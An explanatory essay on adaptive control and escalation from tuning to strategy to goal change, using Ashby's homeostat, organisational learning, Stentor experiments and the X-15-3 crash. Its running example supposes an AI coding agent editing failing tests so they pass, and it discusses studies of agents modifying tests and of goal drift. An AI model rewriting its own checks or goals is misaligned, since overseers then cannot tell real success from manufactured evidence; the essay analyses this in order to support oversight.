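# When an AI agent should revise its strategy rather than its parameters

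## Adjusting, changing strategy and changing goals

An agent here is anything that acts, registers the result and acts again, such as a program, a pilot, an animal or a firm. An agent that keeps failing at a task can adjust the details of its method, switch to another method, or revise its goals so that a result that used to count as a failure now counts as a success. The systematic study of self-correcting systems began in the 1940s as cybernetics, the science of control and communication in animals and machines. Organisation theorists and AI developers later adopted parts of it.

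Suppose a user asks an AI coding agent, a language model that can edit files and run programs, to speed up the search page of an online shop. The project has forty automated tests, each of which checks one piece of the software's behaviour. The agent adds an index of all products, which the software builds once, at start-up, and four tests fail. The agent reads the error messages and corrects a counting mistake, after which three tests fail. It raises a memory limit, and two fail. Ten rounds later, the same two still fail because both check that a newly added product appears in the search results, and an index built only at start-up cannot contain it.

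Changing the memory limit won't fix the two failing tests, which look for new products that the start-up index doesn't include. The agent could change its strategy and replace the start-up index with one that updates whenever a product is added. Or it could change its goal by editing the two tests so that they no longer look for new products, and all forty tests would then pass.

The memory limit is a *parameter*, which is a setting that the agent can tune without changing its strategy. (In machine learning, the word usually means the weights of a neural network, which are just one example.) The start-up index is the *strategy*, which is the plan, method or structure within which the agent tunes its settings. The user's desire for a fast search page that finds every product is part of the *governing goals*, which are the aims, limits and standards by which people judge success. The *inner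 loop* quickly corrects actions or settings while the strategy stays fixed. The *outer loop* works more slowly and replaces the strategy, structure or rules when the inner loop is not enough. *Escalation* is the move from tuning parameters to changing strategy, or from changing strategy to changing goals.

*The Agent Use of Agent Beings* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) writes the coding agent's inner loop as a feedback equation. Let cₜ be the state of the code at step t, aₜ an edit, and yₜ the list of pass or fail results from k tests. Then cₜ₊₁ = Edit(cₜ, aₜ), and the model chooses its next edit based on cₜ, aₜ and yₜ. The tests only provide feedback, and nothing in the equation changes them.

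Agents often change tests, and often with good reason, because a test suite is only a proxy for the user's goal and can misrepresent it. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends treating a passing patch as a hypothesis about correctness. It cites an audit of SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software issues, in which stronger tests exposed 345 patches that had wrongly passed. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) examined 1,259 performance fixes by coding agents and found that 472 of them (37%) changed at least one test file. Of these, 56% added test cases, 25% modified existing ones and 19% did both. Only three fixes removed any.

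Modification is the ambiguous category. Most of the test files that OpenAI's agent Codex modified in that sample were "golden files" (stored copies of the output a program should produce) in a single project. Regenerating a golden file changes what counts as passing. Whether that is upkeep or cheating depends on whether anybody wanted the output to change, which can't be determined from the test file alone. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) removed the ambiguity by using tests that contradict the specification, so that any pass means the agent broke the specification.

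### The levels are relative

An autopilot computes each correction as u = K(r − y), where r is the attitude the pilot wants, y is the attitude the instruments measure, and K is the gain, which converts the error into a movement of the controls. K is a parameter for a pilot or engineer who can adjust it, but within the feedback loop it is part of the structure, because the loop uses K to correct errors and cannot correct K itself.

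Whether a quantity is a variable or a parameter depends on what the observer includes in the system. The British cybernetician W. Ross Ashby, in *Design for a Brain* (1952), defined a parameter as any variable left outside the system under study, and held that parameters and variables do not differ physically. In his example of a pendulum, the angle and speed are variables and the length is a parameter. Lengthening the string from 40 to 60 centimetres makes the pendulum follow a different path from the same starting point. If the observer counts the length as a variable too, the same change is merely a different starting state of a larger system. Di Paolo (2006), in *A framework for adaptive behaviour*, connects this ambiguity to timescale, since a quantity that changes slowly enough can be treated as fixed relative to a faster process.

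Organisations add a complication, because their parts have goals of their own. In *Organizational Learning II*, Argyris and Schön (1996) give the example of a bank that introduces just-in-time paper processing in one division. For that division, it is a better way of doing the same job, but it may force the bank to change the norms by which it assesses every division. Whether a change is one of parameters or strategy therefore depends on whose loop is being considered and what that loop holds constant. The new index is a change of strategy for the coding agent, but only one of hundreds of software fixes for the shop's owner.

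### Two traditions, two second loops

Ashby describes a second loop that takes over when the first fails, and so do Argyris and Schön. Ashby's second loop changes how the system behaves but keeps its goals fixed, while Argyris and Schön's can change the goals themselves. Readers often treat the two as one idea, but this difference matters most to anyone supervising the agent.

Ashby called an animal's behaviour adaptive if it keeps the animal's *essential variables*, such as body temperature or blood sugar, within the limits needed for survival. A kitten that meets an open fire for the first time may paw at it or walk into it. An experienced cat sits at a distance that keeps its skin neither too hot nor too cold, and moves as the fire grows or dies down. The whole pattern of reaction has changed between kitten and cat, while the tolerable range of skin temperature has stayed the same.

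If an autopilot is connected the wrong way round to the ailerons (the hinged surfaces that roll an aircraft), every correction increases the roll. An ordinary autopilot would keep making these corrections. Ashby's homeostat, a machine that changes its own internal connections, would do so only until the deviation grew large enough to trigger a change. It would then keep changing its connections, with level flight still as its goal, until some new arrangement brought the aircraft level. Ashby named this property *ultrastability*.

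Argyris and Schön instead define *single-loop learning* as learning that changes strategies, or the assumptions beneath them, without changing values. For example, marketing managers engage in single-loop learning when monthly sales fall short and they devise a new strategy to bring sales back to target. *Double-loop learning* changes the values and norms themselves. Under these definitions, everything Ashby's kitten has learned is single-loop learning.

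| What changes | In the coding example | Ashby | Argyris and Schön |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameter | The memory limit | First feedback | Single-loop learning |
| Strategy | The start-up index gives way to one that updates | Second feedback | Single-loop learning |
| Governing goals | New products no longer have to appear | Outside the basic scheme | Double-loop learning |

How a change in the middle row is classified can depend on the definition. Argyris and Schön's earlier definition, from 1978, reproduced in the profile *Chris Argyris*, counts a change in an organisation's "norms, policies and objectives" as double-loop. A policy can be a strategy, so some changes that are double-loop under the 1978 definition are single-loop under the 1996 one.

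Part of the confusion comes from what Argyris and Schön borrowed from Ashby. They credit the distinction to him in a footnote, then liken double-loop learning to changing a thermostat's setting so that it holds the room at a new temperature. Argyris (1982), in *Organizational Learning and Management Information Systems*, had used a slightly different image, a thermostat that questions its order to hold 68 degrees. Ashby instead wanted to know what sort of thermostat, put together at random, could "rearrange its own parts to get itself stable for temperature". In his account, someone outside the device changes the setting.

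Wang and colleagues apply the borrowed idea to AI agents. Their framework, Agent Cybernetics, gives an agent a region of acceptable states, Ω. A fast inner loop keeps the agent inside Ω. If violations persist, a slow outer loop "restructures Ω itself". Wang and colleagues present this as Ashby's ultrastability, but it goes further than his basic scheme, in which the region stays fixed and the behaviour changes until it falls within that region.

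One proposal for coding agents is a checkpoint every 20 to 50 steps, when the software around the model shows it the original specification again, with lists of completed work, pending work and failing requirements. If the list of failing requirements does not shrink for m checkpoints in a row, the outer loop reformulates the goal or calls in a human.

There is a good case for a loop of this kind, because specifications can be wrong and tasks can change while the work goes on. If two of the forty tests had contradicted each other, no index could have passed both. But the list of failing tests would also stop shrinking if the specification were sound and the design bad, as in the search example, or if the design were sound and the agent not good enough to carry it out. Persistent failure is therefore a sign that something above the parameters may need to change, but it isn't enough to identify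 what. The remedies that Wang and colleagues list for the outer loop differ just as much. Breaking a goal into new sub-goals can preserve the user's aim, reformulating the goal may change that aim, and asking a human hands over the decision.

### Why the difference matters for oversight

When an agent changes its strategy under fixed goals, its overseer can judge the new strategy by the old standard. If the user runs the same forty tests on the new index and passes rise from 38 to 40, that is evidence that the new index works better. If the agent instead rewrites the two failing tests, the score rises by the same amount, but the agent has produced the evidence of its own success. An overseer who sees only the score cannot distinguish the two cases. A change of goals should therefore be treated as a separate act that needs the consent of whoever the goals belong to. Argyris and Schön, who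 favour double-loop learning, concede that new values may turn out to be undesirable, and that only a critique of the particular change and of the inquiry that led to it can establish whether they are.

Goals can also change without any escalation to review. Wang and colleagues describe *goal drift*, in which an agent hundreds of edits into a task works increasingly to make the current piece of code compile and less to meet the original specification. No single step looks like a decision to change the goal. They propose returning regularly to the specification to guard against this, and they warn that a design that doesn't separate routine upkeep of a goal from its revision will end up either rigid or prone to drift.

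Fixed goals don't guarantee safety, though. Ashby's second loop rejects any arrangement that drives the essential variables past their limits and keeps the first one that does not, even if others would be better. If none of the forty tests checks that the search page hides customers' private data, a new index that exposes the data will pass as easily as one that protects it. An overseer who approves a change of strategy because it meets the old standard is assuming that the standard covers everything that matters.

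Ashby uses "parameters" differently from the definitions above. In the later wording of his definition (1960), which Principia Cybernetica Web's *Ultrastable System* reproduces, the second feedback acts on "step-mechanisms", components that hold one value until some variable crosses a limit and then jump to another. He wrote that these mechanisms act "as parameters" to the part of the system that reacts to its environment. Because they determine how that part reacts to everything it meets, they are structure in the terms above. They correspond to the choice of index in the coding example, not to the memory limit. Ashby's second loop is therefore not an inner loop, even though it changes what he calls "parameters".

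### Too soon, too late, and back and forth

If the coding agent had thrown out its index after the first run, it would have been right by luck. Two of the four failures needed only small repairs, and nothing yet distinguished the other two from them. Escalating too soon is an error called *premature restructuring*. An agent that regularly makes this error discards designs that a little tuning would have saved, and replaces each with a new one that has faults of its own.

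The ten fruitless rounds are an example of the opposite error, escalating too late. For a coding agent, this may waste only time and computing. It is far more serious when the failing strategy does damage while it runs, as with the reversed autopilot, where each correction makes the next one more urgent. Di Paolo asks how a truly essential variable can go out of bounds without killing the animal. Ashby's answer, at least for living things, was to use two boundaries. The values that trigger a change of behaviour must lie closer to normal than the values that kill, so that the animal changes its behaviour while it can still survive. How much closer depends on how long a new strategy takes to find and to work.

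Ashby quotes the biologist Jennings on an organism that escalates its responses rather well, trying the least disruptive ones first and not going back to those that have already failed. *Stentor*, a single-celled pond animal that lives attached in a tube, at first ignores a stream of coloured particles. Then it bends aside. If that fails, it briefly reverses the current that carries food to its mouth, and after that it contracts into the tube, which ends the irritation at once but also stops it from feeding. If the particles are still there when it comes out, it contracts immediately, without trying the earlier responses again. It keeps doing this until its foot comes loose and it swims off to build a tube elsewhere.

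The third failure, *oscillation*, is repeatedly over-correcting or switching between strategies without settling. In the inner loop, too high a gain can make each correction overshoot, so that the next has to undo it. In the outer loop, a coding agent might drop the start-up index because it misses new products, adopt one that updates continually, find that this slows the page, and go back to the first. Each switch addresses a real fault in the current strategy, but neither index stays in place long enough for the inner loop to tune it. Lowering the threshold for escalation is the obvious way to avoid acting too late, but it makes this switching more likely.

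## Ashby's homeostat and its rule for rewiring

Ashby built the homeostat in the 1940s and gave it the central chapter of *Design for a Brain*. Its only task was to keep four magnets near the middle of their range, which made it easy to see when and why it changed its own connections. How readily it did so depended on two settings. One was how far a quantity had to stray before the machine changed its connections, and the other was how long it then waited before changing them again.

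### How the machine works

The homeostat has four identical units, each with a pivoted magnet on top. In front of the magnet is a trough of water with an electrode at each end, so the voltage in the water changes steadily from one end to the other. A wire on the magnet dips into the trough and picks up a voltage that depends on where the magnet points. A valve turns this voltage into a current roughly proportional to the magnet's deviation from the centre. The current goes to all four units, including the one that produced it, and in each it runs through a coil that pushes the magnet one way or the other. Each magnet's movement therefore affects all the others, and their movements affect it in turn.

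Each current passes through two controls before it reaches its coil, one for its direction and one for the fraction that gets through. Each of the four units has four inputs, so there are 32 settings. Under some combinations, all four magnets move to the centre and return there when somebody pushes one aside, but under others the movement from a small push grows until the magnets reach the sides.

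The water slows the magnets, so that a magnet's speed depends roughly on the sum of the pushes it receives. In simplified form,

dxᵢ/dt = Σⱼ aᵢⱼxⱼ

where xⱼ is the deviation of magnet j, and aᵢⱼ is the strength and direction of its effect on magnet i. While the a's stay fixed, the magnets correct (or fail to correct) one another continuously. This is the machine's inner loop.

For the outer loop, Ashby used stepping switches, rotary switches that move round one position at a time, to set some of the a's. Each unit has one switch with 25 positions, and each position puts different values into the circuit. He took the values from a published table of random numbers. The four switches together give 25⁴, or 390,625, combinations. When a unit's magnet swings about 45° from the centre, a relay closes and the unit's switch keeps stepping to the next position until the magnet is back inside 45°.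 The relay then opens and the switch stays where it is.

In his formal statement of ultrastability, Ashby uses "field" to mean the set of paths that the main variables would follow from every possible starting point. Each combination of switch positions gives the magnets a different field. The machine keeps the first field that doesn't lead to a trigger point, without comparing fields or predicting which will work.

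### Three settings fail and the fourth holds

In the simplest demonstration, Ashby wired a single unit back to itself, which reduces the equation to dx/dt = sax. Here a is the value set by the stepping switch, and s is the polarity of the connection, +1 or −1, which Ashby could reverse by hand. After a push, the magnet returns to the centre if sa is negative, and moves away from it faster and faster if sa is positive.

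At first the magnet was stable and returned to the centre when Ashby pushed it. He then reversed the polarity, so the same value of a drove the magnet outwards. When it passed 45°, the switch stepped to a new value, which happened to have the right sign, and the magnet returned. Ashby reversed the polarity a second time, and the magnet moved outwards again. The switch went through three positions that left the unit unstable. The fourth had the right sign, so the magnet returned to the centre and the switch stopped.

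The three failures did not make the homeostat's fourth trial any more likely to succeed. If half the values on the switch have the right sign, each trial has a one-in-two chance of success, and one search in eight will begin with at least three failures. An engineer who knew that somebody had reversed the polarity would have reversed it back in one step. The homeostat's main attraction is that it works without such a diagnosis.

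With two units, Ashby reversed the effect of the first magnet on the second. The switch eventually settled on a value that reversed the second magnet's effect on the first, which cancelled the change. He compared this with surgery on animals. Decades earlier, the experimenter Marina had cut two muscles from a monkey's eyeball and reattached them in swapped positions, so that the muscle that used to turn the eye outwards now turned it inwards. After the wound healed, the monkey's two eyes still moved together. The resemblance is suggestive, but to explain the monkey's recovery this way, Ashby had to assume that losing coordinated vision triggers random changes in the brain, and he had almost no direct evidence that it does.

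Ashby also tried a disturbance he hadn't thought of when he designed the machine. He joined two of the magnets with a light glass fibre, so that they could only move together. The three units he was running became unstable, and the switches moved to new settings that made the units stable again. When he removed the fibre, the system became unstable again, because the new settings depended on the fibre.

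*Associative Memory for Non-Stationary Environments* (Li, 2026) treats the homeostat as a forerunner of computer memories that must cope with a changing world. Li considers a configuration that persists after the original disturbance has gone to be a kind of memory. A setting persists until something triggers another change, but the fibre test shows that it may work only under the conditions in which the machine found it.

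Ashby expected the homeostat to cope with reversed ailerons in the same way as with reversed polarity, although he concedes that it would need a gyroscope and is not well suited to the job. He concludes from this that to make an ordinary linear system of a thousand variables stable, a designer must set at least a thousand parameters correctly at the same time. For an ultrastable system of the same size, the designer has to specify only about six things, including which variables are essential and where the triggers lie.

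Ashby overstates the safety of an ultrastable pilot when he writes that it "could safely be joined to the ailerons at random". The designer has less to specify, but the pilot then has to find a working connection by trial and error in flight. If the aircraft behaved as the magnet did after the second reversal, it would roll past the trigger and stay there through three wrong connections before the fourth levelled it.

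### When to switch, and how long to wait

Ashby sets out five conditions for trial and error. An organism makes trials only when something irritates it. Each trial lasts for a finite time. Trials continue for as long as the irritation does. Each new trial differs from the last but is not better than it or specially related to it. The process stops at the first trial that relieves the irritation. In the homeostat, irritation means a magnet deflected beyond 45°.

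The first condition keeps the outer loop from acting during ordinary corrections. If somebody nudges a magnet a few degrees, the inner loop corrects it and the relay stays open. Li argues that if the switches stepped in proportion to the inner loop's error, the machine would jump from one configuration to another without settling.

The trigger must lie short of the fatal limit, and it must also act on a variable that registers the harm. Ashby cites a medical report on a seven-year-old girl who seemed normal except that she could not feel pain. At the age of one she had a broken and dislocated arm and did not complain. Her mother several times smelt burning flesh and found her leaning against the hot stove. The damage was severe, but it never affected any variable that would have made her move away.

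In *Design for a Brain*, Ashby says little about the delay between trials until he discusses the machine's faults. A separate device, which he left out of the circuit diagram, let the switches move only about once every two to three seconds. Without this delay, the machine could reach a good setting and leave it before the magnet had time to return. If the delay is too long, a bad setting has time to do serious damage.

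Invented figures for the autopilot show how switching connections too quickly or too slowly can be fatal. Suppose the autopilot changes its connections whenever the roll is beyond 45°, a wrong connection adds 10° a second, and a right one removes 5° a second. If the roll has reached 55° when a right connection comes up, the aircraft needs two seconds to get back to 45°. An autopilot that switches every second will discard the right connection halfway through the recovery. If it instead waits five seconds, a single wrong connection takes the roll from 45° to 95°, and the aircraft is rolling over.

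A delay of two seconds doesn't solve the problem either. One wrong connection then takes the roll to 65°, and a right one would need four seconds to bring it back, so the device drops the right one after two. Ashby's relay responds only to whether the deviation is beyond the limit, not to whether it is shrinking. A device that also measured the direction of change could keep the right connection while the roll was falling and abandon the wrong one early. Ashby gives no method for choosing the delay, though control engineers later supplied such methods with formal waiting times between switches. He says only that science knew little about the best delays in animals, and that animals surely often fail by giving up too quickly or persisting too long.

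### The failures Ashby admits

Ashby wanted to copy the living brain, so he accepted that his model would fail wherever animals fail. That is a reasonable defence of a brain model, but it doesn't help anyone who wants to use the rule to control something.

The rule can also fail when danger is sudden. Ashby imagines a homeostat with a powerful spring that drags the magnets away from the centre if the machine reaches one particular state. The homeostat would do nothing to avoid that state, because no magnet would stray far enough to close a relay as the machine approached it. Animals have the same weakness. A stalking cat avoids alarming its prey for as long as possible, and anyone who poisons vermin must make sure that the first dose kills. Ashby's rule works only when harm builds up gradually enough to trigger rewiring some time before it becomes fatal.

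Two other faults are peculiar to the homeostat. The first is that it has no partial success, so a setting that almost works counts for no more than a hopeless one. In the single-unit run, it had no success after three trials and complete success after the fourth, whereas a puppy gets steadier on its legs from day to day.

The machine also loses old adaptations when it acquires new ones, unlike a child, who can learn two times three without forgetting two times two. If the machine adapts to one environment and then to a second, it has to search again from the beginning when it returns to the first.

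Ashby partly solved this by reversing one connection from time to time, so that the machine alternated between two environments. A setting that suited only one of them failed at the next reversal, while the first setting that suited both survived. But settings that suit every environment quickly become rare as the number of environments grows. If one setting in ten suits any given environment, and a search for a single environment takes a second on average, then a search for N environments takes 10ᴺ⁻¹ seconds, which is 100 seconds for three environments and about 320 billion years for twenty.

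### Why restructuring should be local

The same arithmetic applies to the number of variables in a single environment. Ashby supposes that each of N variables has a probability p of becoming stable in any one second, and compares three arrangements, using N = 1,000 and p = ½ as his example. In the first, a field must stabilise all the variables at once. In the second, the variables become stable one after another, each starting only when the one before has finished. In the third, they all search at the same time but independently.

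| Arrangement | Average time | With N = 1,000 and p = ½ | Printed in *Design for a Brain* |
|---|---|---|---|
| All at once | 1/pᴺ | 2¹⁰⁰⁰ seconds, about 3 × 10²⁹¹ centuries | About 3 × 10²⁹¹ centuries |
| In sequence | N/p | 2,000 seconds, about 33 minutes | About 8 minutes |
| In parallel | About log₂N + 1.3 seconds when p = ½ | About 11 seconds | About half a second |

Two of the printed figures are wrong. Ashby's own formula for the sequence, N/p, gives 2,000 seconds, and he seems to have multiplied by one half instead of dividing by it. His rough formula for the parallel searches, 1/p, gives two seconds, not the printed half second. Two seconds is only the average wait for a single variable, and the whole system has to wait for the slowest. About 500 of the 1,000 variables become stable in the first second and about 250 in the next. After ten seconds roughly one is left, and the last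 takes a little over 11 seconds on average.

The corrections don't affect the argument, because 11 seconds and 33 minutes are both negligible compared with 10²⁹¹ centuries. The gap arises because only some arrangements keep partial successes. When all the variables must succeed together, having 999 stable doesn't help if the thousandth fails, because the next trial disturbs them all. In the other two arrangements, a variable that has become stable stays stable while the rest go on searching.

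Ashby gives an example with the last digits of passing number plates. Anyone waiting for ten consecutive cars to end in 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 9 will have to watch about ten billion cars. Anyone who may wait for a 0, then for the next 1, then for the next 2, will need about a hundred. (Ashby prints "about fifty", again too low by half.)

The outer loop should therefore change only the part that is failing. A system divided in this way also avoids the two faults peculiar to the homeostat. It can be partly adapted, because some parts can be stable while others are still searching, and it keeps its old adaptations while it finds new ones. The drawback is that independent parts may have to learn the same thing separately, as happens in a sea anemone. If an experimenter feeds one side of its mouth scraps of meat and of filter paper soaked in meat juice, that side learns to reject the paper after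 eight or ten trials. The other side still accepts the paper and has to learn for itself.

The calculation also assumes that the variables don't interfere with one another, but in most real problems some do. For example, when a learner driver who can only just keep to the middle of the road changes gear, the car veers towards the pavement. Ashby's answer was a system whose parts interact only some of the time. He argues that if such a system has N variables but only k are active at once on average, it is about as hard to stabilise as a system of k variables.

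An old adaptation can survive a new one only if there is a wall of constancies between them, Ashby's term for variables that stay fixed and so prevent changes on one side from reaching the other. In the online shop, the coding agent can replace the search index without disturbing the checkout if the data passed between them keeps the same form.

This leaves open how the system finds out where to divide a problem. Ashby thought the division would happen without help. Suppose eight variables can become stable either as two groups of four or as a single whole. With p = ½, a given group of four takes 16 seconds on average to become stable together, and all eight take 256. The system will therefore usually find the smaller solution first, and that solution then persists. This works if the environment actually divides into groups. Ashby says adaptation to the most densely connected environments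 may be impossible.

### A ladder of responses

Local restructuring limits how much a failed trial can destroy. Trying the least drastic responses first also limits the damage, as when *Stentor* bends aside and abandons its tube only as a last resort. Ashby presents this behavior as probable ultrastability, and its trigger and stopping rule fit. His fourth condition fits less well, since it requires only that each trial differ from the last, while *Stentor*'s responses become increasingly drastic.

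For half a century, researchers doubted that *Stentor* behaves like this. In 1967 two behaviourists, Reynierse and Walsh, failed to reproduce the sequence that Jennings had described in 1906, and specialists came to regard his account as discredited. But Reynierse and Walsh could not obtain Jennings's species, *Stentor roeseli*, and had used *Stentor coeruleus*, which prefers to swim about and swam off whenever they applied the coloured particles.

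In *A Complex Hierarchy of Avoidance Behaviors in a Single-Cell Eukaryote* (2019), Dexter, Prabakaran and Gunawardena repeated the experiment with the right species. Jennings's carmine powder rarely produced a reaction, so they used plastic beads suspended in a solution of sodium azide. They released the beads in pulses through a fine needle beside each cell and filmed the cell's response.

Few of the cells went through the full sequence, and individuals varied a great deal, which Jennings had not reported. The order still held. All 44 cells that detached had contracted first. Forty-four cells both contracted and showed a milder response (bending, or a change in the beating of the cilia), and in 40 of them the milder response came first. This second result is better evidence for an ordered sequence, because contraction was so common that it would often have preceded detachment by chance.

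The last step, detaching, did not depend on how many contractions had already failed. The share of cells still attached fell by about half with each contraction. The fitted rate was 0.689, so the chance of leaving after any one contraction was 1 − e⁻⁰·⁶⁸⁹, or 0.50. Dexter and colleagues compare this to a fair coin toss, which would leave about one cell in 32 still attached after five contractions. Jennings had described a cell contracting for ten or fifteen minutes and staying in its tube a little longer each time, which suggests that irritation builds up until it passes some threshold, but a constant chance of leaving doesn't require any build-up.

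However, the researchers timed each pulse by watching whether the cell had come to rest, so they could not tie a response to a particular pulse or rule out that the cells were reacting to azide as it accumulated. They speculate that the ladder may spare the cell from having to detach and settle again when it has already found a good place to hunt.

### The control of aim

The homeostat's switches can change how the magnets behave but not the 45° limit. Ashby deals with changes to the goal separately, under the heading "The control of aim", and describes two ways to make them. The more direct is to move the limits. If the triggers surround the range from 0 to 5, an ultrastable system will keep the variable in that range. If somebody moves them to surround 15 to 20, the same system will search until it keeps the variable there.

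The other way is to change the sensor and leave the limits where they are. Suppose a system changes its connections whenever the signal it receives leaves the range from 0 to 10, and the signal depends on some outside quantity a. If the sensor sends 5a − 20, the signal stays in range only while a is between 4 and 6, so the system will hold a near 5. If the sensor sends 5a + 5 instead, the system will hold a between −1 and 1 with the same limits.

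Ashby also imagines a mobile machine that seeks bright light. A red filter over its sensor will make it seek red places, and a green filter will make it seek green ones. By the same reasoning, a faulty sensor that always sent a signal of 5 would make any behaviour acceptable, because no change in *a* could activate the trigger.

Ashby used the trigger to train the homeostat. He connected three units and moved the first magnet. If the second moved the same way, he forced the third to an extreme position, which made the switches step. After two such punishments, the second magnet moved the opposite way, and it kept doing so in later tests. The machine's goal was still to keep its magnets within 45°, but Ashby's punishments meant it could do so only if the second magnet moved the way he wanted.

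The limits need not be defined in terms of the task. Di Paolo describes robots that steer towards light and whose essential variables are the activity levels of their own artificial neurons. When a neuron's activity is too high or too low, its connections change. He had evolved the robots to seek light with normal vision and to keep their internal changes small. When he swapped their left and right sensors, they became unstable and their connections began to change, until they moved towards light again. Their recovery presumably depended on the link that evolution had set up between internal stability and finding light. Principia Cybernetica Web's *Homeostat* defines the machine's structural changes as adaptive "relative to these values", meaning those it keeps within limits, and the robots illustrate why the choice of values matters.

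In Wang and colleagues' framework, an AI agent can change its aim as well as rewire itself, because its outer loop can redraw the region of acceptable states. They suggest that the agent could first simulate possible new goals in a world model, its internal representation of the task and its surroundings. A simulation could show what a new goal would lead to, but the agent would still need a standard that it was not about to replace to judge whether that result was acceptable. In the homeostat, the equivalent of redrawing the region would be a device that raised the relay's angle whenever the switches had stepped too many times. The stepping would soon stop with the magnets still far from the centre, and anyone who watched only the switches would conclude that the machine had adapted.

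## The X-15-3 accident and later safeguards against oscillation

The homeostat changed its own connections whenever a magnet moved too far. The flight controller of the X-15-3, an American research aircraft of the 1960s, could change only the strength of its corrections, and a person had to decide when this was no longer enough. On 15 November 1967 nobody made that decision in time, and the aircraft broke up in the air, killing its pilot, Major Michael Adams. Control engineers have since worked out how a machine can switch controllers by itself without starting a new oscillation.

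### How the MH-96 set its gain

NASA and the US Air Force made 199 flights with three rocket-powered X-15s between 1959 and 1968. A B-52 bomber released the aircraft at about 45,000 feet, and the highest flight reached 354,200 feet, where there is almost no air. Control surfaces work by deflecting air, so they do very little at that height, and the pilot steers with small rocket thrusters instead. On the way down, the air thickens quickly and the surfaces become powerful again, so a gain that suits one part of the flight is badly wrong soon afterwards.

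Pilots of the first two X-15s selected the gains themselves, while the X-15-3 had a Honeywell controller, the MH-96, that set them automatically. The controller turned each stick movement into a desired rate of rotation, compared this with the measured rate, multiplied the difference by the gain and moved the tail surfaces accordingly. A higher gain made the aircraft follow the pilot's commands more closely, but if the gain was too high, each correction overshot.

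The MH-96 used the start of this overshooting to find the highest usable gain. NASA's *Experience with the X-15 Adaptive Flight Control System* (1971) describes a gain changer that raised the gain until the system began to oscillate on the verge of instability, then adjusted it to keep the oscillation below a preset size. Dydek (2007), in *Guaranteed Margins and Performance for an Adaptive Flight Control System*, reconstructs this part of the controller with the formula

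s = |F(δ)| − k

where δ is the controller's output, F is a filter that passes only the frequencies at which instability would appear, and k is the largest acceptable oscillation. While s is negative, the gain rises slowly. When s becomes positive, the gain falls quickly.

With this method, designers did not need accurate knowledge of the aircraft's aerodynamics. The handling did not change even when engineers coated one tail surface with half an inch of experimental heat-shield material. During re-entry, the MH-96 damped the aircraft's swings earlier than the conventional system on the other two X-15s, before the forces on the aircraft had built up. NASA considered the X-15-3 superior for flights out of the atmosphere.

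Unlike an ordinary autopilot, the MH-96 had a second automatic loop that could correct the gain of the first. But this second loop only tuned a parameter. The strategy of running the gain as high as the oscillation allowed stayed the same throughout every flight.

### How the gain could go wrong

The stability of such a loop depends roughly on the gain multiplied by the effectiveness of the control surfaces. Suppose, with invented figures, that oscillation begins when this product reaches 10. In thin air, where the effectiveness is 1, the gain can rise to 10. If thicker air then raises the effectiveness to 20, the product becomes 200, twenty times the threshold, and the gain has to fall to 0.5 to bring it back to 10.

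In the X-15-3, slack in the control linkages delayed this drop in gain. As long as the surfaces moved too little to take up the slack, there was no oscillation for the gain changer to detect, so the gain could stay at its maximum while the aircraft descended into denser air. The gain dropped only after a disturbance set the surfaces moving.

The gain could also drop when it should have stayed high, because turbulence, rapid stick movements and electrical noise produced signals like those of a real oscillation, and the gain changer responded to them in the same way. In one episode NASA describes, electrical noise weakened the MH-96's control so much that the pilot switched from its automatic thrusters to the manual ones.

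Large commands were more dangerous because they could drive the electronics to their limits, and a signal stuck at its limit does not show a small oscillation. The gain changer then raised the gain when it should have lowered it. The oscillation grew until the surfaces were moving as fast as their hydraulics allowed, 26° a second, and then became self-sustaining, which engineers call a *limit cycle*. The same tail surfaces controlled both pitch (nose up or down) and roll, so one motion could leave no available movement for the other. This briefly made the aircraft uncontrollable in roll on two flights.

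The gain changer had a sensible limit on oscillation, but in the conditions where the limit mattered most, its sensor could lose the signal.

### The flight of 15 November 1967

*The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident*, by Barshi, Statler and Orr, reports that Adams separated from the B-52 at 10:30:07 with all systems working normally. One minute later, at about 90,000 feet, the motor of an experimental probe in a pod on the right wingtip began to arc. The arcing disturbed the aircraft's electrical system until 10:33:53. Nobody had operated this probe on a high-altitude flight before.

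At 10:31:28 Adams reported warning lights for the flight computer and the instruments. Six seconds later he switched the main attitude instrument to a mode for precise tracking. He also switched several readings to the computer, although its warning light was still on. From 10:31:40 he rocked the wings for an experiment, banking further than the plan specified, and the nose began to drift slowly to the right.

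The aircraft reached its peak altitude at about 10:32:51. At 10:33:05 Adams took direct control of the thrusters with the left-hand stick but left the MH-96 engaged. At 10:33:39 he said that the aircraft seemed "squirrelly". At 10:34:01, almost three minutes after the arcing began, he said that he was in a spin.

After three turns the aircraft came out of the spin at 10:34:30, upside down in a 45° dive. It was at about 118,000 feet and flying at nearly five times the speed of sound. Seven seconds later the MH-96 entered a limit cycle, driving the control surfaces back and forth at their maximum rate of 26° a second. The aircraft began to break up 17 seconds later, at 10:34:54.

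People on the ground had signs of trouble from the first minute. Barshi and colleagues' record of the radio messages lets readers compare some of these signs with what ground control told Adams soon afterwards.

| Time | Sign of trouble | Message from ground control |
|---|---|---|
| 10:31:07 | Data from the aircraft becomes erratic, and its altitude and speed no longer match the radar | 10:31:13: Adams is on track |
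| 10:31:58 | Adams again reports the computer and instrument lights | 10:32:14: he should check a computed angle |
| 10:32:28 | Adams reports losing the pitch and roll dampers, which suppress unwanted motion | 10:32:43: he is looking "real good" |
| 10:34:01 | Adams reports a spin | 10:34:03: he should retract the experiment and see to the camera |

During the wing-rocking, someone on the ground had also noticed unusually large movements of the control mechanism and told the flight controller that Adams was having a control problem, but the experiments continued.

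### What started the accident and what destroyed the aircraft

*X-15 in flight*, an Edwards Air Force Base photograph caption, blames the crash on a "non-robust adaptive controller" and attributes that judgement to a NASA report. The timing doesn't support this common account as a full explanation, because the limit cycle began 36 seconds after Adams reported the spin and so cannot have caused the spin.

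In 2014 NASA published a new review to settle lingering questions about the accident, *A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident* (Dennehy, Orr and colleagues, 2014). The review describes it as the only aerospace accident to kill a crew member on a vehicle with an adaptive flight control system. Barshi and colleagues, who all worked on the review, conclude that the arcing triggered the accident and that the high-frequency limit cycle produced the loads that destroyed the aircraft. They trace the arcing to a management decision not to require environmental testing of experimental equipment unless it counted as "flight critical", although a fault in the probe could reach flight-critical systems.

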